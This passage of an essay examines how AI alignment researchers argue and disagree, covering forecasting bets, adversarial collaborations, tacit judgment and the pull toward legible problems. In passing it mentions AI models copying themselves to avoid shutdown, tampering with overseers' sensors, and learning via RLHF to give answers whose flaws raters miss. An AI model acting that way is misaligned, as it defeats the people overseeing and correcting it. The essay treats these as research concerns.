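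In a later transcript, Yudkowsky conceded to Ngo that GPT-3's abilities were some evidence for a view close to Christiano's. Yudkowsky also thought it would be the wrong move to directly explain his model of how chimpanzees and humans differ, so Ngo asked how they should proceed. The model seemed to matter to their disagreement, but Ngo couldn't examine it unless Yudkowsky shared it.

Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about how suddenly AI would transform the world. Christiano's essay "Takeoff Speeds" had argued that the change would probably be fairly gradual. On September 14, Yudkowsky responded to the essay live, and the two then discussed it. MIRI (2021) published the transcript that November. About a week after the first discussion, they talked again, this time with Cotra, and MIRI lists concrete predictions about AI progress among the topics.

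One forecast from their exchanges was about whether an AI would be able to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high school students, in any year from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky thought this more likely than Christiano did. In the comments on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano and a reader discussed details such as which kinds of problem machines could already solve easily, and how likely the organizers were to put one in the hardest slot. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced models that had earned unofficial gold medals by solving five of the six problems, as Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* reported.

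Yudkowsky's forecast was better, but how much this should change anyone's view of the larger question depends on how far apart the two forecasts were. Another reader of *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* worked through an example in which Yudkowsky ended up with twice Christiano's weight. Someone who started with no preference between the two men would then favor Yudkowsky by 2 to 1, which is useful evidence but far from conclusive. The bet was also only loosely connected to the original dispute, because AI that improved gradually but quickly could also have won a gold medal by 2025.

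### The forecasters' experiment

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how people make predictions, ran a more structured test. It used adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why and what evidence would settle the disagreement. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes how 22 people spent eight weeks in April and May 2023 reading, writing forecasts, and arguing online and in video calls. Open Philanthropy supported the project with a $150,000 grant.

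Half of the participants were worried about AI and half were skeptical. The eleven concerned participants were all experts in relevant fields, referred by Open Philanthropy staff and the effective altruism community. The skeptics were two experts and nine "superforecasters", people with excellent forecasting records. The median skeptic worked for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31.

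Participants forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The skeptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned participants' median fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants who changed their forecasts didn't attribute the change to the arguments. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

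The groups looked for cruxes that would mostly resolve by 2030. For each candidate, the researchers wanted to know how likely the event was and what probability a participant would give to catastrophe if it did or didn't happen. To illustrate a fairly informative question, they describe someone who puts the probability of catastrophe at 25% and considers an event with a 20% chance of happening. If the event happens, this person's estimate falls to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, the estimate rises to 29.7%.

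One of the best cruxes for both groups was whether METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar organization would find that a model could copy itself autonomously and avoid shutdown. The skeptics had not found theoretical arguments persuasive but said they would respond to a demonstration. The concerned group would worry less if years passed without one. The median pair of participants had forecasts 22.7 percentage points apart, and Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to reduce that gap by only about 5%, to about 21.5 points, whereas Ana and Ben's single experiment removed their whole disagreement.

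The other strong cruxes mostly differed between the two groups, as Lewis would have expected. The concerned participants' top questions were about alignment and alignment research, while the skeptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems that try to gain power. Popular topics such as AI's near-term economic effects weren't strong cruxes for either group. Whether their own peers would change their minds was a very informative question for both groups. The researchers think this is mainly because when people you trust change their minds, something surprising has probably happened. That is a sensible reason to update, but the other side can't learn anything about AI from it.

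Both groups could summarize the opposing arguments well, so their disagreement didn't come from misunderstanding each other. They also agreed on more than their headline forecasts suggest. The skeptics put the chance that AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically important mental work by 2100 at 90%, and the concerned group put it at 88%. Over the next thousand years, the skeptics put the chance of some severe harm from AI at 30% and the concerned group at 40%. But the concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the skeptics by 2450.

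The researchers trace much of the remaining disagreement to differences in broader outlook. Skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while concerned participants started from the many species that died out after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. Concerned participants were also more willing to trust multi-step theoretical arguments. The project made real progress by Sabien's standard, because both sides learned where they disagreed, but it is discouraging for anyone who hoped that good arguments would bring the forecasts together. The groups were small, though, and one was mostly professional-quality forecasters while the other was entirely experts, so the difference in outlook may partly reflect their training.

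An earlier and larger FRI tournament had a similar result. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that specialists and superforecasters had four months and a financial or other incentive to share their best arguments, but neither group materially changed the other's views.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing near-term accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall on 38 of that tournament's questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Both groups underestimated AI progress. An outsider can't tell from these results which group to believe about 2100.

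Small changes of mind are common in adversarial collaborations on other subjects too. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (2025) surveyed scientists who had taken part in them. About 34% reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% gave answers the researchers classed as complicated. Scientists rarely gave up their original theory, but they often understood better when each theory held. FRI's participants had less chance to learn this because they could not run the decisive experiments and had to wait for 2030.

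### What an audience changes

People who weren't involved in a public exchange can still build on it. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, summarized the long debate between Ngo and Yudkowsky in the Alignment Newsletter's *Disagreements between alignment "optimists" and "pessimists"* (2022). He set out Yudkowsky's case in numbered steps, so that a reader could object to a particular one. When Shah later debated Yudkowsky, Rob Bensinger of MIRI relayed comments from the public discussion to the participants, according to the transcript, *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (2022). A reader of the Olympiad post opened a public prediction market on the bet.

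Outsiders can also notice that a question is badly posed. One reader of FRI's results found the focus on extinction confusing, because he or she thought it perhaps five times less likely than other extremely bad outcomes from AI. The same reader asked whether AI would count as having displaced humans if people chose to follow the advice of AI systems that represented their interests well. Two participants could give very different dates for displacement because they were imagining different things. *Why They Disagree* sorts speakers' premises in AI risk debates from a popular podcast into definitions, facts, causes and moral claims, which did not require the speakers' help.

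An audience also makes it harder to admit where an argument is weak. Sabien describes how someone who wants to win may hide their true crux in a list of eleven supporting points, hoping the opponent will waste time on the others. People have more reason to want to win when colleagues and funders are watching.

In the argument over Lewis's essay "Contra double crux", Sabien's natural response to disagreement was to offer to double crux about it, but Sabien worried that readers would see the offer as a bid for status. At least one reader withdrew a vote for the essay because the discussion had begun to feel like a fight. Sabien had also complained that no skeptic had volunteered to try the method in public, and Lewis declined to. He reasoned that if hundreds of reported successes hadn't persuaded him, one more conversation shouldn't either, even one he took part in.

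Fear of losing face can't be the only reason people so rarely change their minds in these exchanges. FRI anonymized its participants' quotes, even standardizing their spelling, and their forecasts still barely moved. Most of the questions they chose will resolve in 2030, when readers can compare the answers with what each group said it expected.

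## The case for judgment that cannot be fully stated

The forecasters in FRI's experiment could accurately summarize each other's arguments but barely changed their forecasts. That would make sense if people's beliefs often don't depend on the arguments they exchange. Jan Kulveit had argued this in June 2022 in *Limits to Legibility*, a reply to people calling for legible and transparent reasoning.

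### Search and intuition in AlphaGo

Kulveit uses AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, as a model of an expert. AlphaGo has roughly two parts. One searches through possible sequences of moves, and the other is a neural network that estimates how promising a position is.

The search behind an AlphaGo move is easy to show as justification, because it consists of board positions that a person can replay. The network's estimate is more like a feeling. It depends on a huge number of games, and nobody can usefully trace it back to particular ones. Kulveit thinks the search, though easier to explain, is the less important part of AlphaGo's reasoning.

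He thinks people reason in both ways too. They can write down some of the steps, while other mental processes give them only a feeling about the answer. In his view, mastering a field often means training the processes that produce those feelings. An expert's explicit reasoning then starts from judgments the expert can't break down into steps.

One commenter objected that the search tree and the network are both far too big for anyone to read. The reply was that people can prune the tree to a few readable lines of play, but can't do the same with the network's arithmetic.

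The comparison also gives the norm's defenders some support. DeepMind's Go programs play much better when they search than when they use the network alone, so explicit reasoning adds a lot even to excellent intuition. The network also developed that intuition from games with known results.

### Reasons that come after the conclusion

Kulveit also thinks that the mind uses one process to reach conclusions and another to justify them. He writes that people with good insight into their own thinking may notice that they believed something because of a feeling and came up with a plausible argument for it afterwards.

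Double crux would have trouble if people can't state the real reasons for their judgments. Suppose a researcher distrusts a plan for supervising AI systems because she has watched many similar plans fail. Pressed for a reason, she tells a colleague that the plan needs too much human labor. The colleague shows that the labor would be cheap. She seems stubborn because she still distrusts the plan, but her distrust never depended on the cost of labor.

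Engineers could similarly have AlphaGo look for a few sequences of moves that agree with its network's estimate and present those as the explanation. A listener might well find them convincing and still have only a superficial idea of why AlphaGo rated the position highly.

Kulveit predicts that a strong norm of legibility would do three harms. People would feel more pressure to invent arguments for what they already believe. They would make worse judgments, just as a Go grandmaster would play worse if he chose the moves he could best justify. And they would give up good intuitions after someone refuted a poor argument for them.

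His example of the last harm is a conversation about whether to teach someone Getting Things Done, a system for organizing tasks. A friend feels it won't help this person but can't say why. When pressed for reasons, the friend cites a couple of Twitter threads about studies of similar techniques. The other person points out that the studies are weak, and the friend backs down. But the friend's feeling came from meeting about a hundred people on various courses, not from the studies.

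That story works only if the friend's feeling was a good one. People also drop bad intuitions when they lose an argument, and the norm's defenders would count that as a success. Kulveit's case therefore holds only if experts' intuitions are fairly often better than the arguments they can produce on demand. He supports this with introspection and the comparison with Go. In a later review of his post, he wrote that replacing smart intuitions with legible arguments may be the most common cause of problems among rationalists, but he gave no examples.

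### Taste among alignment researchers

Kulveit believes that some of the main cruxes in alignment are currently impossible to argue legibly. When Kulveit wrote, Yudkowsky and Christiano had each spent more than a decade thinking about AI safety. He thinks they often disagree because their tastes differ, which affects how much weight they give an argument and how good or bad a possible future looks to them. If so, a newcomer persuaded by a few of either man's arguments is like someone who has seen only a few selected sequences of moves in a game.

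A more recent account, *Taste = saying things that are obvious* (Africa, 2026), describes taste from a collaborator's point of view. It is about the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving, who has repeatedly said that his suggestions are nothing special and simply seem obvious to him. Africa finds that they often change how he thinks about a project. In one project on whether AI models can tell that they are being tested, Irving suggested replaying data from real use, which required few resources. Africa and a colleague tried a different approach first, and found after a few months that replaying the data worked very well. In another project, Irving advised them to map out the possible designs before choosing one. They didn't do enough of this, and Africa thinks it made their good results harder to interpret.

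Africa thinks a remark can be obvious to one person because of tacit knowledge that the listener lacks. If that is right, asking Irving for his reasons might not reveal much, because he doesn't notice which parts of his thinking need explaining. Africa considers whether he is just overrating someone he admires, but rejects the idea because of cases like these two. However, he picked the cases himself and doesn't count the suggestions that didn't help.

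### Mistakes in the right direction

A researcher may also have no argument yet because the work is at an early stage. In April 2022, Adam Shimi, then working at the alignment company Conjecture, wouldn't have bet on any existing proposal for solving alignment, but he wanted people to put more work into many of them. Shimi (2022) argues in *Productive Mistakes, Not Perfect Answers* that science usually advances through partly wrong ideas. For example, Copernicus's model of the solar system did not at first predict observations as well as Ptolemy's.

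The title comes from the mathematician Goro Shimura's recollections of his friend Yutaka Taniyama. Andrew Wiles later proved Fermat's last theorem by proving a conjecture that Shimura and Taniyama had formulated. Shimura recalled that Taniyama made many mistakes, "mostly in the right direction". Shimura tried to imitate this but found it hard.

Shimi went through several alignment agendas in this spirit. One was the Alignment Research Center's work on eliciting latent knowledge, which looks for ways to get an AI system to report what it knows. He disagreed with how the center stated the problem and with every proposed solution, but valued the work because it pushed people either to solve the problem or to explain why they couldn't. He doubted that anyone would build AI modeled on the brain before other kinds of advanced AI, but thought Steven Byrnes, who researches such AI, had found a good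 way to bring results from neuroscience into alignment.

Shimi also wanted a variety of researchers, because each way of looking at a problem eventually stops turning up new evidence. Einstein was a weaker mathematician than Henri Poincaré, who had worked on the same problem in physics. According to Shimi, Einstein succeeded because he was unusually good at spotting evidence in what physicists already knew.

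Shimi gives a reason for every agenda he discusses, but he objects to waiting for an obviously convincing approach. He borrows a habit from the investor Paul Graham, who hears a weak-sounding startup idea and tries to work out what great company it might become. Under the explicit-reasoning norm, the researcher has to make the case for a project, whereas under Graham's approach the person judging the project does part of that work.

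One reader of Shimi's essay pointed out that many ideas that looked like garbage at first really were garbage, and asked whether the ones that turned out well had anything recognizable in common at the time. The reader also noted that a scientist following a strange idea, as in Shimi's historical cases, might end up solving some important problem, but alignment researchers need to solve a particular one.

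Researchers may not have long to do this. Shimi assumed a deadline of 5 to 15 years, and the early end of that range is now only months away. He conceded that fundamental science has usually taken longer, but hoped researchers could speed it up by studying what had slowed it in the past.

### Curiosity and theories of impact

Another forum commenter made a related argument about whole fields, drawing on Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*. The commenter read Kuhn as saying that fields that aim directly at practical problems tend to make little progress. In this account, physicists fill gaps in their models whether or not anyone needs the answer, and their knowledge accumulates, while nutrition researchers go straight to what people should eat and never build the foundations. The commenter also mentioned Richard Feynman, who got stuck when he tried to work on important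 problems and recovered by playing with the mathematics of whatever interested him.

The commenter concluded that a good share of alignment researchers should not focus too closely on a theory of impact. A funder could pay someone to solve an open problem in the field without knowing what the solution would be good for.

I don't think the contrast between physics and nutrition is strong evidence on its own. Louis Pasteur worked on practical problems in brewing and winemaking, and helped to found microbiology. The commenter also gave virology as an example of curiosity leading a field astray. In this account, virologists pursued questions they could study with the tools of molecular biology and neglected how viruses spread through the air, and some did dangerous experiments because they were curious about the results.

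So the commenter proposed asking for more justification when work is riskier. Researchers would need a clear theory of impact for anything likely to make AI much more capable, but not for harmless work driven by curiosity. Some people should also start from the goal and look for problems that curious researchers have missed. MIRI's worry about probability theory applies here because it is sometimes hard to know in advance which work is harmless.

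### Research with no cruxes to offer

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen's *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment* (2025) is for people who want to work on what he considers the hardest part of the field. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI with abilities as broad as a person's.) He assumes nobody is close to knowing how to find a solution. In his view, minds are big, complicated and in some ways alien to the concepts people use to think about them, so he expects researchers who discuss only tidy empirical or mathematical questions to miss what matters. He warns that the most important problems tend to be illegible, and that people who work on them will find it harder to get funding, jobs, mentors and collaborators.

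He still expects careful thinking. Researchers have to doubt their own ideas until they understand the fundamental reasons those ideas can't work. They should notice when they secretly hope an idea is good because it would bring them recognition or money. He recommends trying to break about five complete proposals for safe AGI, then coming up with one or two and breaking those as well. This takes a lot of explicit reasoning, but its purpose is to correct the researcher, and an outsider might see very little of it.

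A commenter suggested that Benson-Tilsen hold a public dialogue with someone more hopeful about the mathematical research he had compared to "mathematicians screwing around". He was willing, but expected it to be frustrating. He described his position as basically a guess about methodology for developing theory, which made cruxes "doubly/triply hard" to find. The two would disagree about how best to look for a theory that neither has, and it is hard to imagine a result next year that would change either one's mind.

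### What a penalty on inarticulate researchers would cost

If some people have good judgment that they can't explain, a program that selects for good explanations will turn some of them away. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that 1,000 people apply for 100 places. Their judgment and their skill at stating reasons each follow a bell curve, and the correlation between the two is 0.3. Articulate applicants then tend to have somewhat better judgment, but with many exceptions.

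If the program could see judgment directly, it would take the best 100, whose judgment would be about 1.75 standard deviations above the average applicant's. That is the average for the top tenth of any bell curve. Now suppose it takes the 100 people who are best at stating reasons. They are 1.75 standard deviations above average at that, but with a correlation of 0.3, only three tenths of the advantage carries over to judgment:

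- Selecting on judgment itself: 1.75 standard deviations above average
- Selecting on stated reasons: 0.3 × 1.75 = 0.53 standard deviations above average

The program would admit about 22 of the 100 applicants with the best judgment and reject the other 78.

Nobody has measured this correlation for alignment researchers. If it were 0.7, the people selected on stated reasons would be about 1.23 standard deviations above average in judgment, and the penalty would do much less harm.

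The illustration is also a little unfair to the norm, because no program can observe judgment directly. Even with a correlation of 0.3, selecting on stated reasons works better than a lottery, which would admit only about 10 of the best 100. The sensible response is to add other evidence. Suppose an applicant's track record also had a correlation of 0.3 with judgment and was unrelated to how well the applicant stated reasons. A program that weighted the two equally would admit people whose judgment was, on average, about 0.74 standard deviations above the applicant mean.

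The closest real figures come from MATS, a fellowship that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors. For its summer 2026 cohort, 393 applicants took a written test of research taste, in which they evaluated a hypothetical research direction. According to MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?*, in a random pair of applicants, one whom mentors had ranked for a place and one whom they hadn't, the ranked applicant would have the higher test score about 63% of the time. On the usual bell-curve assumptions, I calculate a correlation of just under 0.3 between the test scores and whatever the mentors were looking for. This measures something different from the correlation in the illustration, because the mentors were choosing people they wanted to work with, which involves much more than judgment, and they seem to have known the test scores.

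A separate score for skills and experience predicted the rankings about as well as the taste test did, and the two were almost uncorrelated. That supports using several kinds of evidence together.

MATS (2026) also gives a reason for caution about measures that are easy to score. In three earlier cohorts, a standard coding test predicted who got in but not how mentors later rated them. This may be partly because the program had already rejected most of the low scorers, which makes any remaining relationship harder to detect. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* reports that all the measured application features together explained 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' ratings, depending on the cohort. It concludes that applications can probably identify the people least likely to succeed, but that ranking applicants within the top fifth is largely guesswork.

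Benson-Tilsen has suggested testing newcomers to the hardest problems more directly, by paying them to investigate from scratch for one to four years. He admits this would be expensive for everyone involved.

### Cranks have intuitions too

Someone who has misunderstood the field can also use every argument for tacit judgment. They can say that the important part of their thinking can't be put into words, that new ideas always look bad at first, and that critics are asking for the wrong kind of proof. They may feel as sure as an expert does.

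A commenter on *Limits to Legibility* who broadly agreed with Kulveit feared a version of this in which people never have to explain their reasoning or defend their track record. They respond to requests for an explanation by appealing to intuition and their track record, and if someone criticizes that record, they reply that past mistakes don't make them wrong now and that the critic has to engage with the argument.

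Kulveit's answer is that an expert doesn't have to analyze an intuition, but should describe what trained it and how reliable it has been. In his improved version of the conversation about Getting Things Done, the friend admits to having no transparent explanation, but says the feeling probably comes from meeting about a hundred people on courses and that similar feelings have been right more than half the time. Kulveit would also like some people to specialize in very transparent reasoning while others mostly try to get better at the work itself.

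This is close to what Van Nostrand and Muehlhauser accept, since both allow gut feelings that are labeled as such. Kulveit also asks for an intuition's track record, and he thinks people should follow the intuition if it has outperformed legible analysis.

His own example shows why the details of the record matter. If three quarters of people who try a new task system give it up, someone who predicted failure for everyone would be right 75% of the time without knowing anything about the individuals, so being right "more than half the time" may not show any insight. The friend is also relying on memory, and may remember correct predictions better. Another commenter suggested making the feeling more specific, for instance by predicting that this person will use the system for two weeks and then stop, which a listener could check fairly soon.

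In alignment, a researcher's record is often too short to distinguish good judgment from luck. Suppose one has had ten hunches about which agendas would work out, each with an even chance of being right by luck, and seven were right. Someone tossing a coin would do at least as well about 17% of the time, so about five in a group of 30 researchers with no taste would have a record at least that good. Ten settled hunches about whole agendas would be a lot for this field. Even the Olympiad result favored Yudkowsky over Christiano by only about 2 to 1.

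It is also harder to say what trained the intuition than it is in Go. Benson-Tilsen gives the kind of description Kulveit asks for, saying that he tried to solve the hard problem for about a decade and mentored other people "with unknown success". This is candid, but it doesn't tell a reader whether that decade of thinking made his intuitions more accurate, because so little happened in that time to correct them.

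When outcomes are missing, people can still check whether experts' intuitions agree. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), ten AI safety researchers scored 135 experiment proposals written by an AI model. When two researchers compared the same pair of proposals, they preferred the same one only 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. If every pair had a right answer and the researchers made independent mistakes, this would imply that each was right about 62% of the time.

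The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues compared the new scores with those of researchers who had not been in the same discussion. Overall agreement was 49%, so discussion alone didn't help. But when a researcher reported strong confidence after the discussion, agreement was 68%, compared with 59% for strong confidence beforehand. This gives Kulveit some support, because a feeling of confidence seems to be informative. It also supports his critics a little, because the feeling was more informative after the researchers had explained themselves to someone.

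In the recorded discussions, 17% of their disagreements arose because one of them had misread the proposal, and 9% because one didn't know about relevant earlier work. Giving reasons is a good way to find mistakes like these. Another 23% came from different expectations about, for example, how well a technique would generalize, and 21% from different views of how to weigh importance, tractability and novelty. These differences are much closer to what Kulveit means by taste.

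The study is a weak test of the best judgment in the field. The researchers had between six months and four years of experience in AI safety, and sometimes judged work outside their specialty. They had 90 minutes for each batch of 15 proposals, or about six minutes each. A reader of *TASTE* on LessWrong objected that this was too little time to form a considered opinion. Agreement among researchers also doesn't show that their judgments are accurate, since a researcher with unusually good taste would often disagree with the others.

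Kulveit's answer works best for judgments that events soon confirm or refute. Africa learned within months that Irving had been right about replaying data, and colleagues who wrote down such suggestions before the results were known could build a useful record in a few years. Such a record would be a good reason to trust a researcher about the next experiment, but a much weaker reason to trust them about which agenda will matter for AI systems that nobody has built.

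## Whether the demand for legibility steers effort to the wrong problems

The disagreement so far has been about whether stated reasons or trained intuition better guides researchers to good problems. A third position is that if colleagues, funders and companies reward work whose value they can easily see, researchers as a group may crowd into problems that are easy to explain, even if each of them reasons well about their own project. Wei Dai and John Wentworth both think something like this has happened in AI safety, though they give different explanations.

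### Solving the problems that leaders can see

Dai had often said he wanted more philosophers to work on alignment. But when he heard Joe Carlsmith was joining Anthropic to do that, he felt bad and couldn't say why. One morning in November 2025 he woke up with an explanation, which he posted as *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*.

Dai thinks company leaders and policymakers are unlikely to release an AI, or let anyone else release it, while safety problems they understand look unsolved. Solving one of these problems therefore removes a reason to wait. The company releases its AI sooner, which leaves less time to work on the illegible problems that its leaders haven't noticed or don't understand.

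Dai concludes that work on highly visible problems has low or even negative value, and that work on unseen problems is worth much more. He also concludes that making leaders understand an unseen problem is almost as good as solving it.

These conclusions need different premises, as a made-up example shows. Suppose an AI system has one safety problem that leaders can see and one that they can't. Researchers are on course to solve the visible problem in six years and the unseen one in five. If new researchers join the work on the visible problem, that work will take four years instead of six.

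| What leaders do | What researchers do | Release | Visible problem | Unseen problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for problems they can see | Carry on as before | Year 6 | Solved | Solved |
| Wait for problems they can see | Speed up work on the visible problem | Year 4 | Solved | Open |
| Wait for problems they can see | Speed up that work and explain the unseen problem to leaders | Year 5 | Solved | Solved |
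| Release in year 4 regardless | Carry on as before | Year 4 | Open | Open |
| Release in year 4 regardless | Speed up work on the visible problem | Year 4 | Solved | Open |

Work on the visible problem does harm only if leaders would have waited for a solution to it, a serious problem they can't see remains, and the lost time matters. If the unseen problem would take twenty years to solve, a release in year 4 instead of year 6 would bring the disaster forward by two years but wouldn't cause it. Dai himself has argued that a short pause in AI development may be worth surprisingly little compared with a long one. If so, a small speed-up may also do surprisingly little harm.

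The claim that explaining a problem is almost as good as solving it depends even more on leaders being willing to wait. In the third row, the explanation prevents a disaster because it leads them to hold the AI back for another year. If they would release it in year 4 regardless of what they are told, the explanation helps only by attracting more researchers to the unseen problem.

Dai's preference for unseen problems can be justified even if leaders are not patient. Researchers and funders probably overlook many of the same problems that leaders do, so one more person working on those problems may make a bigger difference. But the problem has to be real, and somebody has to be able to make progress on it. In his comparison, Dai assumes that the two kinds of problem are equally tractable.

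### Leaders who release anyway

Many readers doubted that leaders would wait. One called the expectation that they would "the halt assumption" and pointed out that unsolved alignment problems are already visible, yet nobody powerful is moving to stop. About a week after Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, publicly called itself "MechaHitler", the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI. Another reader expected competition to push companies into releasing a system even if someone had clearly shown a 20% chance of catastrophe.

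The Grok case is weaker evidence than it looks. Another reader replied that current releases aren't that dangerous, so a company that tolerates an offensive chatbot might still hold back an AI it expected to kill people. Nobody has yet seen how leaders behave when they believe an AI would do that.

Dai answered that he could restate the argument in terms of problems "actually likely to gate deployment", whether or not leaders understand them. His examples of problems that companies do delay deployment to fix include a model that helps terrorists build biological weapons and a model that says it wants humanity to go extinct. For xAI, he suggested, the most important one is probably "wokeness". The restated argument still supports his first conclusion, but the conclusion now covers much less, because a great deal of alignment research is about none of these problems.

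The argument may not even cover Carlsmith's job, which prompted it. One commenter expected Carlsmith to work on Anthropic's model spec, a document that sets out how the company's AI should behave, and thought Anthropic was extremely unlikely to delay a release over a mediocre spec. If so, Carlsmith's work would make dangerous AI somewhat safer without changing when it arrives.

The same commenter challenged the assumption that the problems are equally tractable. They argued that problems often become visible because researchers can now demonstrate them in an experiment, which is also when they become easier to solve. The best time to work on a danger may therefore be shortly after everyone can see it. Dai, by contrast, thinks that trying to solve a problem can have negative value once leaders understand it, and that researchers should then consider moving on. Another reader objected that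 most problems are understood gradually, and that trying to solve a half-understood problem is a good way to help people understand it.

Failed attempts can also help. A reader gave the example of research on jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules. If defenses keep failing, the published results give policymakers a reason to be more cautious. Dai's argument is about what happens when researchers solve a visible problem, but much research on such problems mainly shows how far away a solution is.

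Dai also anticipated a reply based on Christiano's defense of RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. On this view, researchers must learn to align current models before they can align systems much more capable than their supervisors, so a visible problem may be a step toward a less visible one. Dai questioned how much solving the less visible problem depends on solving the visible one first. He would also ask Christiano whether some even less visible problems are safer and more valuable to work on.

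Wentworth, an alignment researcher who agreed with much of Dai's post, cared less about timing. He thought that people often solve visible problems in ways that make the unseen ones worse, and gave RLHF as his main example. Raters can reward only what they notice, so a model may learn to give answers that look good but have flaws the raters miss. This argument doesn't depend on leaders waiting for anything, but it needs evidence about each method, because it wouldn't apply to a technique that fixed a visible problem without hiding another.

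### Which problems nobody sees

Dai's post contained no examples of illegible problems, and readers kept asking for some. One reader described a possible world in which the visible problems are mostly the important ones, leaders don't wait, and Dai's post moves scarce researchers from urgent work to "fruitless navel-gazing". Dai replied that examples would distract people, because a problem that seemed real to him but was illegible to most readers would not seem like a problem to them.

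That describes the difficulty fairly, but someone whose worries were unfounded could give the same answer. Dai soon gave a better one in *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* (2025), which lists about 25 topics he had written about over the years. Some are purely philosophical, such as what probability is and what moral claims mean. Others concern how powerful AI might affect people. It might give someone control of a space colony or a vast virtual world, and that power might corrupt their values or reveal what their values had always been. AI might also manipulate people without anyone intending it to. The last item on the list is the problem of illegible problems.

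The human problems on the list are fairly easy to follow. A skeptical reader thought the entries were either already clear and compelling, or esoteric and could wait until people had built an AI that accepts correction. Dai objected to waiting because the people doing the correcting might have bad values. He suspects that human morality often comes from status games that amplify arbitrary values, with frightening results.

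The skeptic also proposed that researchers try to tell a clear story in which an unsolved problem leads to catastrophe, and keep track of how long they had tried. The longer they went without finding one, the more likely it would be that the problem never causes a catastrophe. This test seems reasonable if capable people have really tried. If only a handful have, the lack of a story may just show neglect, which we would expect if Dai's argument is right.

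The best evidence for Dai's view would be a problem that once seemed obscure and later turned out to matter. He says that some of the problems he has raised have become more legible over time, perhaps partly because of him, but he doesn't identify them in the list. Deceptive AI, which Carlsmith says began as theory and later became testable, is one such case. But one case can't show how many obscure worries deserve the same attention.

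After writing out the list, Dai found it hard not to feel "some hopelessness" about making all the problems clear to the people who matter, even with the greatest plausible effort. He hoped that future AI advisers might understand the problems and explain them to leaders. But the advisers would need to be good at philosophy, and he considers the problem of how to make them so largely illegible and neglected too.

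He also suggested persuading leaders that problems they can't see probably exist, so that they don't treat an empty list of known problems as permission to release. A leader could accept this without understanding any of the philosophy. However, it gives the leader no way to judge when it is safe to release, because there could always be another unnoticed problem.

### Searching where the light is

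Wentworth published *The Field of AI Alignment: A Postmortem, and What To Do About It* in December 2024, almost a year before Dai's post. It opens with the joke about a drunk who loses his keys in a park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there. Wentworth thinks most alignment researchers do the same, working on problems where progress is easy instead of those that might decide whether humanity survives.

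Much of his explanation is about who stays in the field. He imagines two new researchers, Alice and Bob. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge from AI systems. She learns why the problem is hard, correctly sees that she is getting nowhere, and leaves to work on governance. Bob spends the same months on debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides so that a weaker judge can find the truth. He gets small but tangible results, so he continues and funders keep paying him. It is easy to see that Bob is making progress on something, but very hard to measure how much his work helps humanity survive.

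If this happened across a field, the field would fill with people like Bob even if nobody intended it. Wentworth notes that the same thing would happen whether or not the easy problems were the right ones. So the mechanism can explain why a field might drift toward easy problems, but we need other evidence to show that this was the wrong direction.

*Focus on the Hardest Part First* describes a simple case in which steering effort to the wrong problem would be a mistake. An agenda needs solutions to all of three problems, A, B and C, and C is by far the hardest. Time spent on A is wasted if C turns out to be impossible, unless work on A helps with C or shows how hard C is.

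A funder could make this worse. Suppose A and B each have a 90% chance of being solvable, C has a 10% chance, and it takes a year to find out about each. The agenda has about an 8% chance of success in any order. A researcher who stops at the first failure will spend an average of 1.2 years on the agenda if they start with C, and 2.7 if they leave C until last. But after the first year, a researcher who began with A has a 90% chance of having a solution to show, compared with 10% for one who began with C, so a funder who renews grants based on results will usually drop the researcher with the better plan.

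Wentworth also thinks people avoid hard problems before any funder gets involved. His third character, Carol, notices that an AI might tamper with the sensors its overseers rely on. She wonders whether anyone could solve the problem without trusting the sensors, sees nowhere to start, and goes back to something easier within seconds. She may later justify this by saying that the easier version is a useful step, or that near-term AI will solve the rest. Most often, Wentworth says, she never thinks about whether her work helps align superintelligent AI, because the people around her already treat it as useful.

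Wentworth's evidence for this is thin. Alice, Bob and Carol are invented characters, and he gives no figures on who stays in the field or why. The nearest thing to an experiment is a workshop where people tried to plan complete solutions to levels of *Baba Is You*, a puzzle game. According to Wentworth, they very reliably made up simplifying assumptions and claimed that the level was impossible without them. People in a puzzle workshop may well behave like this, but that doesn't show how often alignment researchers do.

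It is also unclear whether the explicit-reasoning norm is the cause. Funders in Wentworth's story reward Bob for visible results and never ask him for a theory of impact. If they asked how his results would help with systems far more capable than today's, he might have trouble answering. A colleague who asked Carol for reasons could catch her most common mistake, which is never considering the question. But Wentworth expects little from such conversations, since he thinks someone argued out of one rationalization will promptly find another.

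### When a dismissal needs an argument

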